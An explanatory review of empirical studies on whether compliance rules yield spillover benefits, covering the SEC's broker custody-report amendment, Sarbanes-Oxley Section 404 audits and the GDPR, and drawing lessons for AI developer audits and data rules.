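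Many carrying brokers ran systems they had built in-house years earlier, and they struggled to show auditors how those systems produced their reports. The amendment didn't require any particular software, but some of these brokers switched to *enterprise resource planning* (ERP) software, which joins a firm's accounts, operations and staff records in one system and leaves a clearer trail for auditors.

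The SEC's *Broker-Dealer Reports* (2013), the text of the final rule, forecast that each carrying broker would spend 60 hours a year preparing the report and $150,000 a year on the auditor's examination of it. Neither figure included new software. Several firms and trade groups objected that the SEC had underestimated the costs, but they offered no figures of their own.

### How the comparison works

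The SEC counted 4,709 brokers at the end of 2011, of which 292 were carrying brokers. Carrying brokers make up about 5% of the study's sample, and the rest serve as the comparison group. The amendment also required the comparison brokers to file a short report explaining why they were exempt, which the SEC expected to take seven hours and cost $3,000 in auditor's fees, and it required every broker to complete a new quarterly form about custody. If these lighter duties also led to some investment, the study slightly underestimates the effect of the full rule.

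The method is called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of carrying brokers receiving a complaint in a given year falls from 22% to 16%, while the share among other brokers falls from 10% to 8.4%. The carrying brokers improved by 6 percentage points, but 1.6 of those points probably reflect an industry-wide change. The remaining 4.4 points are the estimated effect of the rule.

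Charoenwong and colleagues estimate this difference with data from 2010 to 2017, using an equation of the form

outcome = a + d + β × (Carrying × After) + controls

where a is the broker's own usual level, d captures what happened that year in the broker's regulatory district, and Carrying × After equals 1 for carrying brokers from 2014 onwards and 0 otherwise. The effect of the rule is β. The controls include the broker's size, its employees' average length of service and the share of them with an earlier complaint on record.

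Carrying brokers were much larger than the others, with an average of 1,468 employees compared with 139. The equation removes any difference that stays constant, but large firms might have been modernising faster anyway. The researchers found that the two groups' investments had moved in parallel before the amendment. They also matched carrying brokers with similar firms, let large firms follow their own trend, dropped brokers that belonged to banks, and tried American banks as the comparison group instead. The estimated effect on first-time purchases of ERP software ranged from 11 to 20 points across these checks, so there is little doubt that the effect is positive, though its size is uncertain.

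### From new systems to fewer complaints

The table lists the main results in the order in which they should have happened. Changes in points are percentage points.

| Outcome | Change at carrying brokers relative to others | Average across the brokers studied |
|---|---|---|
| Has bought a first ERP system (only brokers without one before the rule) | +16.3 points | 10% |
| Number of servers | +19% | 364 |
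| Has software for managing communications | +3.0 points | 26% |
| Adds customer-management technology to its website in a given year | +10.5 points | 18% |
| Adds paid-for website technology in a given year | +10.6 points | 20% |
| Receives a customer complaint in a given year | −4.4 points | 13% |
| Has a case of misconduct reported by a customer in a given year | −3.6 points | 10% |

The first result, 16 points, is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about 1.5 to 31. Nearly 60% of carrying brokers had no ERP system before the rule, and by 2017 only 22% of those had bought one, so most found another way to comply. Brokers that already had ERP software did not add significantly more of it, as the sunk-cost model predicts.

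Carrying brokers also hired, which raised the share of their jobs that involved compliance or the technology behind it by nearly a tenth. They mostly added people with data and software skills rather than traditional compliance staff.

The tools in the next three rows had no direct connection with the amendment. MIT Sloan gives Salesforce and HubSpot as examples of the software, and live chat and fraud detection as examples of the website technology. Such tools are more useful to a firm with orderly records. For instance, a supervisor who notices a strange run of trades in a customer's account can check what the adviser told that customer. Brokers could have bought these tools before the rule, but the rule seems to have made them worth buying.

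The complaints had little to do with the amendment either. Customers most often complained that an adviser had recommended unsuitable investments, misrepresented something or traded without permission. About 21% of carrying brokers received a complaint in an average year, so a drop of 4.4 points means roughly a fifth fewer received one. In a 2022 summary of an earlier draft, Charoenwong and colleagues put the drop at only 2.3%, which suggests that the estimate depends a good deal on the sample and the method.

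It is harder to show that the technology caused the drop in complaints. The researchers combined servers, ERP software and website tools into an index, and the rule raised this index by 0.173 at carrying brokers. Dividing the 4.42-point drop by 0.173 gives about 25.6 points per unit of the index. This instrumental-variables estimate assumes that the rule affected complaints only through technology, so it can't be evidence for that claim. The researchers acknowledge that they can't be certain of the assumption.

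ERP software alone can hardly explain the result. If 22% of the 60% of carrying brokers without a system bought one, the buyers made up about 13% of all carrying brokers. To account for the whole drop, their chance of receiving a complaint would have had to fall by about 34 percentage points, which is more than the average carrying broker's chance of receiving one. The other tools, the extra staff or something else must have contributed.

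The pandemic provides better evidence that technology helps, as advisers worked from home and supervisors could no longer watch them in the office. For brokers that had scored one unit higher on the index in 2017, the chance of a complaint in any quarter fell by 0.7 percentage points relative to other brokers, against an average of 6.7%. The effect was larger where there were more cases of COVID-19. This fits the idea that good records help a firm supervise its staff, though well-equipped brokers may also have been better at handling a crisis in other ways.

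### What the brokers paid

Carrying brokers' IT budgets rose by 24%, and their annual profits fell by an amount equal to 14% of their pre-rule capital. Charoenwong and colleagues describe this fall as about a third of average profits, but that average covers all brokers, most of which are not carrying brokers. The average carrying broker made a small loss over the whole period, so the one-third figure doesn't describe carrying brokers' own profits.

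The averages also hide a large difference between firms.

| Carrying brokers | Change in IT budget | Change in annual profit, as a share of capital before the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Among the largest tenth of all brokers by staff | +4% (not significant) | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| All others | +29% | −21 points |
| Better technology before the rule | not reported | −13 points |
| Worse technology before the rule | not reported | −29 points |

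The researchers also estimated how much brokers saved in damages by avoiding complaints. At the smaller firms, the extra IT spending was more than ten times the saving. They call the estimate a simple exercise, and it leaves out any benefit to reputation or sales. But higher sales would have shown up in profits, and the smaller firms' profits fell. The new tools might have paid off after 2017, when the data end.

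The budget figures deserve some caution because they come from a data company that surveys IT executives and estimates missing figures from details such as a firm's revenue and location. The profit figures come from the brokers' financial statements, but accounting rules let a firm spread the cost of software over several years, so some of the cost may not have appeared yet.

These results favour the weak version of the Porter hypothesis over the strong one. The rule led brokers to adopt technology they would not otherwise have adopted, but the smaller firms had probably been right to avoid it. The study quotes an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that two-thirds of ERP projects lose money.

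The study measured what brokers gained and lost, but not whether the rule achieved its purpose. *Regulatory Tech Costs Can Have Benefits, Too*, an article from Texas McCombs, the business school where co-author Zachary Kowaleski works, notes that the paper does not examine whether customers' assets became safer. Kowaleski considers the costs large but "not just waste". In the terms used for AI, the study found a spillover and, at smaller firms, a negative net effect, but it provides no evidence about differential safety progress.

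### Large firms gained ground

The SEC had warned that the rule could raise barriers to entry and that its fixed costs would burden small carrying brokers more. The researchers looked for effects in three areas, starting with acquisitions. They counted an acquisition whenever a broker or investment adviser disappeared from the public register and at least 90% of its staff were at a single broker the following year. In 2014, large brokers that already had good technology became about twice as likely to make an acquisition as before. Large brokers with poor technology made slightly fewer acquisitions, and small brokers made no more than usual.

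Advisers also became more likely to leave other brokers for carrying brokers, by about 23% of the average rate of moves between any two firms. The shift happened in 2014 and 2015 and then levelled off. Moves in the opposite direction didn't change significantly.

To combine these effects, the researchers used the *Herfindahl index*, a standard measure of how much a few firms dominate a market. It sums the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A market with one firm scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with three equal firms scores 3 × 33.33², or about 3,333. The researchers calculated the index for carrying brokers in each county, using each firm's share of the staff as its market share.

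In counties where carrying brokers employed an above-average share of the industry's staff, the index rose 292.5 points more than in other counties. That is about a third of how much the index typically varies within a county over time (its standard deviation). A county with three equal brokers would see the same rise if one grew to 47% of the staff and the others shrank to about 26% each. The number of carrying brokers in these counties also fell about 7%. Concentration among brokers that didn't have to comply barely changed, so a general wave of mergers in finance is an unlikely explanation.

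Greater concentration isn't necessarily bad for customers, since a large broker with good systems might serve them better than a small one without. The researchers leave that question open. For AI policy, the more useful finding may be that market share shifted to the firms that had to change least.

### Could something else explain the results?

A *placebo test* checks a result like this by looking for an effect where there shouldn't be one. If carrying brokers had been buying more software of every kind, they would also have bought more programs for payroll and job applications. Charoenwong and colleagues found a difference of only 0.5 points for these programs, which was not statistically significant. But the margin of error runs from about −3 to +4 points, so the test can't rule out a general increase as large as the 3 points they found for communications software. It can rule out one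 as large as the increase for website tools, which was over 10 points.

A more serious possibility is that complaints fell because regulators were watching carrying brokers more closely. If so, brokers that sell to ordinary households should have changed the most, because regulators pay special attention to protecting those customers. Customers' complaints did fall mainly at those brokers, but the complaints regulators filed did not change, and a broker's distance from the regulator's nearest office made no difference. Better supervision inside the firm explains this pattern more easily than a stricter regulator does.

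Brokers might also have behaved better because they feared their auditors. If so, complaints would probably have fallen more at brokers whose auditors had few clients with complaints, and at brokers close to their auditor's office, but they did not. Complaints that mention things like forgery, embezzlement or fraud, which an auditor would be most likely to notice, did not fall, while other complaints fell by 4.7 points. This last test is weak because only about 3% of brokers received such a complaint in a given year. Even if these complaints had fallen in the same proportion as the rest, the drop would have been little more than 1 point, too small for the study to detect.

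Brokers invested even though auditors often checked them badly, which is another reason to doubt that auditors caused the investment. According to Tysiac, an editor at the *Journal of Accountancy*, inspections in 2015 found deficiencies in 78% of auditors' examinations of the new compliance reports. Still, the researchers concede that attention is hard to measure and may have played some part.

Two further problems are harder to test. IAS Plus' *Banking & Securities Spotlight* notes that the SEC issued the amendment together with another rule that changed brokers' financial duties themselves. Some of those duties apply mainly to carrying brokers, so the other rule may have caused part of the effect. This matters little for the question of spillovers, since both rules were mandates to protect customers. The second problem is that carrying brokers compete with the comparison group. If they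 hired away that group's best advisers, complaints there would have risen, making the carrying brokers' improvement look larger than it was.

### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

The amendment closely resembles some of the new AI laws. Carrying brokers already had to protect customers' assets, and the amendment mainly required them to show they had reliable ways to do so. Illinois's law likewise requires an auditor to assess a frontier developer's internal controls. If developers respond as brokers did, they will invest in better records and then find other uses for them. However, brokers had to show that they met fixed financial requirements at all times, while AI developers write many of their own commitments and can choose ones their existing systems support.

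The brokers improved their service and supervision, and fewer customers had reason to complain. The study doesn't show that they invented better products or gave better investment advice. The equivalent gains for an AI developer would be catching misuse sooner or dealing with customers' problems faster. Those gains could help it sell its models, but they wouldn't show that compliance helps anyone train more capable ones.

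An AI developer might get more out of its records than a broker does, though. A broker can use its records to find an adviser who misleads customers, but it still has to retrain or replace that person. A developer that finds a fault in its model can sometimes turn the same records into training data, as the company that ranks job applicants did when it corrected its labels. It may therefore be easier to go from monitoring a product to improving it in AI, but the broker study can't show how often firms do so.

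The condition of the brokers' old systems probably matters more. The rule had its clearest effects on firms that lacked modern software, and brokers that already had an ERP system added little. A company that trains frontier models can hardly work without tracking its experiments, data and computing power, so it probably resembles the well-equipped brokers. The brokers that lacked modern software are a better guide to a small company that sells recruitment software and has never kept proper logs. Such a company might gain a lot from a logging rule, but it might also spend ten times what it saves.

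The market effects may not carry over to frontier AI. The amendment bound every carrying broker, from firms with more than 10,000 employees to firms with a handful, and the costs were much harder for the small firms to bear. The American state laws have a revenue threshold that spares small competitors most of the cost, so the rules could even narrow the gap between them and the leaders. Europe's duties for high-risk systems have no such threshold, so they are more likely to cause the kind of consolidation seen among brokers.

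Profit is also a worse measure of the burden of compliance for AI developers than for brokers. A broker can hire a database specialist without taking an adviser away from customers, but a frontier developer that moves engineers or computing power from its next model to compliance could keep its profits and still fall behind.

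## Studies of audited internal controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The brokers' rule extended an idea that American law had applied to listed companies since 2004. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 of the Act covers *internal controls over financial reporting*, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess every year whether these controls work, and Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to test the controls and give an opinion on them. A company fails if it has even one *material weakness*, a fault serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could reasonably go undetected.

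GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the audit office of Congress, explains which companies need the audit. The requirement first applied to companies with a *public float* (the value of shares held by outside investors) of at least $75 million. Smaller companies had to start assessing their own controls in 2007, but Congress permanently exempted them from the audit in 2010. In 2012 it exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC exempted most companies with less than $100 million in revenue.

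Illinois's yearly audit of frontier developers and other proposals for outside audits of AI developers' safety procedures resemble Section 404(b). However, an accounting auditor follows a detailed official standard rather than the company's own framework.

### Weak controls and inefficient companies

Cheng, Goh and Kim (2018), in *Internal Control and Operational Efficiency*, studied 4,300 companies between 2004 and 2013, leaving out financial firms, utilities and companies below the $75 million limit. They expected weak controls to hurt a business because managers rely on the same figures that go into the accounts. The manufacturer Foamex International, for example, reported a weakness in its accounting for labour and overhead costs. A company with this problem may underestimate what its products cost to make and price them too low.

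Cheng and colleagues measured efficiency by comparing each company's sales with seven inputs, including its equipment, cost of goods sold, administrative spending and research. They used *data envelopment analysis*, which finds the companies in an industry that get the most sales from given inputs and scores the rest by how far they fall short. With only one input, if the best company earned $2.00 for each dollar of input and another earned $1.20, the best would score 1 and the other 0.6. With seven inputs, the method scores each company using the weights that favor it most, so a company doesn't lose points just for using more machines and fewer people than its rivals.

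Companies that reported a material weakness scored 0.572 on average, and the others scored 0.663. Much of this gap probably has other causes, since the companies with weak controls were also smaller, younger and more often short of cash. When Cheng and colleagues adjusted for these differences and for each company's efficiency the year before, the gap shrank to about two percentile ranks, roughly the difference between beating 58% of an industry and beating 56%. This adjusted gap compares companies that had been equally efficient the year before, so it is closer to one year's loss than to the total. If the weakness persisted and had the same effect every year, the same equation implies that the gap would grow to about nine percentile ranks.

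The researchers then looked at 915 companies that had reported a weakness at some point. A company that had just repaired its controls gained about 1.8 ranks more over two years than the comparison group. Kim and Goh reported in an earlier version of *Internal Control and Operational Efficiency* that the gap disappeared after repair, but the published results show only an improvement.

Repairing internal controls seems to have helped most where managers already had poor information. Companies whose shares traded least, which the researchers took as a sign of poor information, gained about four ranks, compared with one for the rest. Fixing problems that can cause errors throughout the accounts, such as a faulty computer system or a shortage of trained accountants, brought a larger gain than fixing narrower faults. Smaller companies also seemed to gain more, though the evidence for this is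 weak.

Something other than the repairs may have made these companies more efficient. A company that has just admitted to unreliable accounts may replace its managers, and the new ones may close a failing factory as well as fix the accounts. An inefficient company may also have weak controls because it can't afford good accountants. Cheng and colleagues tried to correct for this by first predicting which companies would report a weakness, and the gap hardly changed. But that correction needs predictors that don't themselves affect efficiency. The predictors that mattered were a recent restructuring, rapid sales growth and the choice of a large auditor, and restructuring very likely affects efficiency.

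Another problem with the repair result is that most of the comparison group consists of years in which the same companies had no weakness to repair, so the study doesn't simply compare companies that fixed a weakness with companies that left one alone. A company will often recover somewhat after a terrible year, whatever it does about its accounts.

Even if good controls make companies more efficient, the comparison can't show how many companies would have repaired their controls without the law, because all the companies in the sample were subject to it.

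### From the accounts to the factory

Down, Schroeder and Shepardson (2022), in *Operational Externalities of Intense Scrutiny over Financial Reporting Controls*, tested whether audits of financial controls affected work that doesn't depend on the accounts, using companies whose manufacturing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects. After auditors began testing these companies' financial controls in 2004, FDA inspectors became less likely to find deficiencies in their manufacturing. Small audited companies also improved relative to companies that had no new duties.

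Starting in 2007, smaller companies had to assess their own controls without an auditor. This milder requirement had a less clear effect. Inspection results at these companies didn't improve over time, except relative to results at companies whose audits regulators had just relaxed.

One possible explanation is that the same control can serve two purposes. A stock count, for example, helps both the accountant and the warehouse manager. A company may also hire internal auditors for the accounts and then have them check other departments. Companies with more cash benefited more, and financially distressed companies benefited less. Down and colleagues conclude that a lack of resources leads companies to concentrate on their financial controls to the detriment of FDA compliance.

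This is a capability spillover only in a loose sense, because the companies became better at following manufacturing rules, not necessarily at inventing drugs. The closest equivalent in AI would be a developer that gets better at protecting customers' data as a result of preparing for an audit of its safety framework. An understaffed developer might instead neglect that data while preparing for the audit.

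### Companies on either side of the size limit

A company with a public float of $76 million is probably much like one with $74 million, except that it must have the audit. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues (2019) used this similarity to estimate the effect of the audit itself, in a working paper covering companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015.

The limit doesn't separate audited from unaudited companies perfectly, because some small companies choose the audit and others must keep it for a while after their float falls below the limit. The researchers therefore used a *fuzzy regression discontinuity*, which allows for this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of companies just below the limit and 80% of those just above it have the audit, and that average audit fees are 30% higher just above it. Being above the limit changes whether a company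 has the audit in only 60 of every 100 cases, so the audit raises fees for those companies by an average of 30% divided by 0.6, or 50%.

In their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, McCallen and colleagues estimate that the internal control audit raised audit fees by 50% and general overheads by 25%. The extra cost fell in 2009 and 2010, but returned to about its early level from 2011, after regulators started pressing auditors to test controls more thoroughly. Audited companies were slightly less likely to report weak controls once small companies had to report on theirs too. But the researchers found no evidence that the audit made companies' accounts more reliable or their warnings about weak controls more informative.

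*Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers*, a later rewrite of the paper, uses a different test. It compares low-revenue companies that the SEC exempted from the audit in 2020 with companies just above the revenue limit. The exempt companies did not report more weaknesses or misstate their accounts more often. Few of them kept paying for the audit voluntarily, which suggests that they had not found it worth the money. Their managers still had to maintain and assess the controls, according to the Federal Register's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020), so the test shows only the effect of removing the audit.

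The number of reported weaknesses is a doubtful measure because a company without an auditor may not notice or report a weakness. Cheng and colleagues left small companies out of their study for this reason. The results on misstatements are more convincing, and they are consistent with an SEC comparison that GAO reproduces. Between 2014 and 2016, about 2.5% of small exempt companies had to make a major correction to their accounts each year, compared with 2.7% of mid-sized audited ones. The rate was higher for newly listed exempt companies, at 4%, but they were generally younger.

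These results are compatible with those on efficiency. Cheng and colleagues compared good and bad controls at companies whose controls were all audited. McCallen and colleagues compared companies with and without that audit, and measured accounting quality rather than efficiency. It's possible that good controls help a company but auditing them adds little.

### What executives reported and how companies avoided the rule

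The SEC (2009) surveyed financial executives soon after 2007 reforms made the audit less demanding. At companies subject to the audit, the average total cost of complying with Section 404 had fallen from $2.87 million to $2.33 million a year. The time of the companies' own staff could account for more than half of this. Of the executives who answered, 73% thought compliance had improved their companies' controls, and 48% thought it had helped their companies prevent or detect fraud. Most saw no effect on the efficiency of operations and financial reporting, and a sizeable minority thought compliance had reduced it.

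Most of those who answered an optional question comparing overall costs and benefits thought the costs were greater, though executives at larger companies were more favourable. People with a complaint may have been more likely to answer. Executives also see the company's bills more clearly than the benefit to investors, whom the law was meant to protect.

In 2011, SEC staff studied whether to exempt companies with public floats between $75 million and $250 million from the internal control audit, and recommended keeping it. Center for Audit Quality's *CAQ Alert 2011-11* (2011) quotes their conclusion that there was no specific evidence that the savings would justify the loss of investor protection. The staff also doubted that an exemption alone would persuade more companies to list in the United States. According to the trade magazine *The Accountant*, they found that financial reporting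 was more reliable when an auditor was involved, which is hard to reconcile with McCallen and colleagues' results. McCallen and colleagues' later study probably isolates the audit's effect better, but only for companies near the $75 million limit.

Companies' behaviour gives another measure of the cost. Dharmapala (2016), in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*, found that after the Act, but not before it, an unusual number of companies had floats just below the $75 million limit. Companies near the limit had reduced their floats by about $1.7 million. He calculates that this reduction would be worthwhile if the audit's total future cost, net of its benefits to the company, were about $4 million to $6 million in today's money. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2016), he acknowledges that there is no direct proof that companies stayed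 small to avoid the rule. Allen (2025), in *Testimony of Abigail M. Allen, on Behalf of Coauthors*, cites a newer study of the same behaviour that implies a cost of 1.8% of market value, or only about $1.35 million for a company worth $75 million.

This behaviour also weakens the comparison at the $75 million limit. If the companies that the audit would hurt most stay below the limit on purpose, those just above it may be able to bear the audit more easily, and the cost for a typical small company could be higher than McCallen and colleagues estimate.

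| Estimate | Companies | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| All Section 404 costs (SEC survey) | Companies with the audit, after the 2007 reforms | $2.33 million a year on average, including $652,000 for the auditor |
| Extra audit fees (McCallen and colleagues) | Near the $75 million limit, 2004–2015 | 50% |
| Rise in audit fees on first needing the audit (GAO) | 98 companies, 2019–2023 | $219,000 (13%) for the median company |
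| Total future cost, net of benefits to the company (Dharmapala) | Near the $75 million limit | $4–6 million |

Allen reports that after the Act, companies that were small, thinly traded and poor at financial reporting were more likely to leave the stock market. More recent research finds no continuing effect on departures, perhaps because the companies that stayed have already paid costs they can't recover. The effect on new listings seems small.

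An AI developer could similarly keep a model's training compute just below 10^26 operations to avoid a state law. A company can reduce its public float without changing its products, but a developer that limits its training compute may end up with a weaker model, even though it spends nothing on compliance.

### Research and patents

The studies of efficiency and accounting quality provide little evidence on whether audited controls help or hinder invention, which matters more for AI developers. Allen and two colleagues studied listed companies that were not yet profitable and relied on outside funding to grow. After Section 404(b) took effect, these companies spent less on research and obtained fewer patents. Their patents also covered a narrower range of technologies and led to fewer later inventions, even after the researchers accounted for the lower spending. The researchers found no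 offsetting improvement in the companies' financial reporting.

Allen attributes the loss of innovation to both the cost of the controls and the change in how the companies worked. Formal controls move decisions up to senior managers, which suits a company refining an established product but can slow down people who need to try unusual ideas and drop them quickly. Mature companies were less likely to lose innovation and more likely to improve their financial reporting. A frontier developer that raises billions from investors to spend on research may have more in common with the less mature companies, even if it is far larger than most of them.

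Other researchers disagree about the wider effect. *SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation* (2019) also reports a significant fall in patents at companies that had to comply, compared with those that could delay compliance because their public float was below $75 million. But Albuquerque and Zhu (2019), in *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?*, found no fall in investment or other risk-taking at small companies that had to comply. They argue that earlier studies couldn't separate the Act's effect from that of other events at the time. Both results could be right if the rule changed what companies researched more than how much they invested. Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 studies in *SOX after Ten Years* and judged the evidence inconclusive on both lost risk-taking and the Act's overall value to society.

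### Repairing weak systems and re-checking sound ones

The evidence is most consistent with the law helping companies when it makes them repair bad controls, and mostly adding costs when auditors keep checking good ones. Cheng and colleagues' one-year gap is about 2% of the average efficiency score. If that means 2% more sales from the same inputs, a company that repairs a weakness gains 2% of its revenue. They cite a survey by the consulting firm CRA International that estimated the first year's cost of Section 404 at 0.46% of revenue for mid-sized companies and 0.09% for large ones. By this rough calculation, a mid-sized company that repaired bad controls would gain about four times the average cost, while one with good controls would pay the cost and gain no efficiency.

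In 2004, 17% of the companies in the sample had a material weakness. If all of them had repaired it, the average gain across the whole sample would have been 0.34% of revenue, which is more than large companies paid to comply but less than mid-sized companies paid. By 2013 only 4.5% had a weakness, and the average gain would have been 0.09%. These are generous estimates of the law's benefit, because they assume that weak controls caused the whole gap, that nobody would have repaired them without the law, and that repair costs no more than ordinary compliance.

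First audits still often find ineffective controls. According to Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures*, 28.4% of companies that filed an auditor's opinion on their controls for the first time in 2021 reported that the controls were ineffective. Later audits could still be useful if they kept controls from deteriorating, but the companies exempted from them in 2020 show no sign of deterioration. There is no comparable test for large companies, because none has been exempted from the audits.

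Repeated audits don't necessarily become cheaper either. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that auditors had spent 3,000 hours testing the company's controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024. The member said fees had risen from about $900,000 to $3 million, faster than the company had grown. Officials at the body that oversees auditors replied that the body's auditing standard had not changed since 2007. Cunningham (2025) argued in testimony to Congress that companies had come to design their controls to be auditable.

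This evidence suggests that Illinois's yearly audit would help a frontier developer most the first time, and only if the developer's procedures were weak to begin with. But accounting systems usually change slowly, while a frontier developer may change how it trains and uses its models within months. Procedures that worked at one audit may no longer work at the next, so auditors could find more to fix in repeated audits of AI developers than in repeated audits of accounts.

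## Studies of rules on how firms manage data

A rule about data could affect an AI model much more directly than an audit of internal controls affects a company's products, because a model learns whatever is in its training data, including mistakes. If a law makes a firm find out where its data came from and how good they are, the firm may end up with a better model.

Suppose, for example, that the company that ranks job applicants trains its model on 100,000 old applications, which 20 contractors labelled in batches of 5,000. One contractor was careless and got 40% of the labels wrong. If nobody recorded who labelled what, an engineer who samples the data will find that about 2% of the labels are wrong, but she would have to recheck all 100,000 applications to remove the errors. With a record of the batches, she can check 100 applications from each, notice that one batch has about 40 errors,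 and relabel only that batch, which means looking at about 7,000 applications in total.

Bank supervisors make a similar argument. ECB Banking Supervision, which oversees the euro area's largest banks, writes in *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025) that good systems for risk data put a bank in a position to use AI. It doesn't measure the effect. Nobody can yet measure it for Article 10 of the AI Act, which sets the data rules for high-risk systems, because the article does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

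Two older sets of rules offer some evidence. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, mostly restricts what firms may do with personal data. BCBS 239, a set of principles for large banks, requires them to document and check their data. Restrictions can reduce the data available to a model, whereas firms that have to document their data keep it and learn more about it.

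The GDPR does contain some duties of the second kind. A firm needs a legal basis for using personal data and must correct or erase the data when people ask, but it must also keep a record of how it processes the data. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that the law encourages firms to set up proper systems for managing their data. If so, some of the benefits people expect from Article 10 should already have appeared in Europe.

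### Less data and less computation

The broadest study of the GDPR's effect on firms is *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026). It uses billing records from one of the largest cloud-computing providers, which show how many gigabytes each customer stored and how many hours of processing it bought. The paper compares about 16,000 European firms with about 16,000 American ones from July 2015 to March 2020, using the same difference-in-differences method as the broker study. It excludes firms that used data centres on both sides of the Atlantic, since the GDPR covered only part of their data.

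Before the law took effect, the two groups had followed parallel trends. European firms stored 12.9% less data in the first year afterwards, and 25.7% less in the second, than if they had kept following the American trend. By the same comparison, their computation was 7.8% lower and then 15.4% lower. (These are differences in logarithms, which slightly overstate the declines. The exact second-year figures are about 23% and 14%.) European firms' storage may still have grown, but more slowly than that of American firms.

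| Firms | Data stored, second year | Computation, second year | Variable cost of data | Total variable production cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | −25.3% | −15.0% | +28.1% | +0.62% |
| Services | −18.0% | −10.0% | +20.3% | +0.16% |
| Manufacturing | −40.4% | −32.2% | +15.3% | +0.08% |

The last two columns come from an economic model. Demirer and colleagues treat the GDPR as a tax on data and estimate how large the tax must have been to explain how firms changed their mix of data and computation. The estimated tax averages 22.4% and is lower for larger firms. It hardly raises total costs because most firms spend little on data. The estimate covers only costs that grow with the amount of data, so it leaves out costs such as a data protection officer's salary and any loss of innovation.

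Demirer and colleagues doubt one possible defense of data rules, that firms merely got rid of junk. Computation fell too, and a firm that deletes files it never opens has no reason to buy less processing. Their argument is good, but it doesn't settle whether the lost data were worth much, because the researchers could see how much data a firm stored but not what the data were or how the firm used them.

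Manufacturers cut their data the most, although their estimated cost increase was the smallest. They may need data less than software firms do. Demirer and colleagues also suggest that manufacturers' data systems may have been less sophisticated, so the easiest way to comply was to hold less data. This is less encouraging than the evidence from brokers, where the firms with the oldest systems were the ones that modernised.

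The study also bears on whether an AI developer could make up for lost data with more computing power. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how readily a firm swaps one input for another when their relative prices change. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.32 to 0.44, so if data become 10% more expensive relative to computation, a firm reduces its data per hour of processing by only 3% to 4%. Firms mostly use the two together, so a rule that makes data more expensive also reduces how much computation they buy. However, these firms were doing ordinary work such as running websites and managing deliveries, and training a large model may be different. The study also excludes multinationals, which include the biggest AI developers.

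The main explanation for the results probably isn't that firms moved their data to another provider or to their own machines, because the results were similar for firms that used only this provider and for start-ups, which seldom own servers.

### Suppliers, apps and start-ups

Most websites rely on outside companies to place advertisements, count visitors or load content. The GDPR made these relationships riskier, because a website may be liable for what its suppliers do with visitors' data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, gave two reasons why this could favour large suppliers. Large suppliers have more resources for compliance, and they may also offer better products, which websites will tend to keep when they have to drop some suppliers.

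*Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) tracked the suppliers of more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%, and the concentration of the supplier market rose by 17%. The rise came mostly from suppliers that use personal data, which makes the GDPR a likely cause. These figures cover only the first week, though, and websites that hastily dropped suppliers in May 2018 could have gone back to them later.

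According to the legal analysis of the GDPR, companies that deal directly with consumers also have an advantage over advertising firms that collect data through other people's websites, because they can ask consumers for permission themselves. By the same reasoning, an AI developer with millions of its own users would suffer less from such a rule than one that buys its data.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the loss of about a third of available apps to the GDPR and find that launches of new apps fell by half. Using a model of the app market, they estimate that the law reduced app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. NBER's summary of the study, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, adds that European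 apps became less intrusive, which was one purpose of the law.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study has no control group. It compares the store before and after the GDPR instead of comparing apps that the law covered with apps that it didn't. If Google had been clearing out abandoned apps at the same time, the estimate of the GDPR's effect would include those removals. The Oxford researchers conclude that the study probably overestimates exits and that other factors may explain the changes better. Their criticism is persuasive for the exit of a third of apps, since many of those may have been unused. The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, but the evidence for it is also a before-and-after comparison.

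In their review of earlier work, Demirer and colleagues cite studies that found investment in technology ventures fell after the GDPR, including a 2021 study by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman. Less money for start-ups could reduce an industry's capability by preventing some firms from being founded, an effect that comparisons of existing firms would not show. The review also cites a study by Ran Zhuo and colleagues, which found no short-term effect on how networks in GDPR countries formed and ended their internet connections with one another.

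### Can the remaining data be better?

Some findings fit the idea that a data rule can improve data. Demirer and colleagues report in their review that Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz found that online tracking decreased under the GDPR but the average value of the data for advertising rose. Miguel Godinho de Matos and Idris Adjerid found that firms became better at targeting customers.

This can happen when the people who refuse tracking are those whose data was least useful. A person who clears her browser's cookies every week looks like a new visitor each time, and leaves the website with dozens of short histories that are nearly useless for predicting what she will buy. If she can refuse tracking altogether, those short histories disappear. The people who remain have longer histories, which make their behaviour easier to predict.

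A firm can lose overall even when the average value of its data rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a website has 1,000 histories worth €1 each. If it loses 200 of them and the remaining 800 are worth €1.10 each, the average rises by 10% but the total falls from €1,000 to €880. An AI developer would face the same trade-off. Removing bad examples can help a model, but removing a fifth of all the examples may do more harm than good.

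The improvement also didn't come from managing data better. The website didn't trace or correct anything, and its visitors decided which histories it lost. So the result shows that a smaller dataset can be more useful per record, but it provides little evidence about whether documentation makes a firm better at using data.

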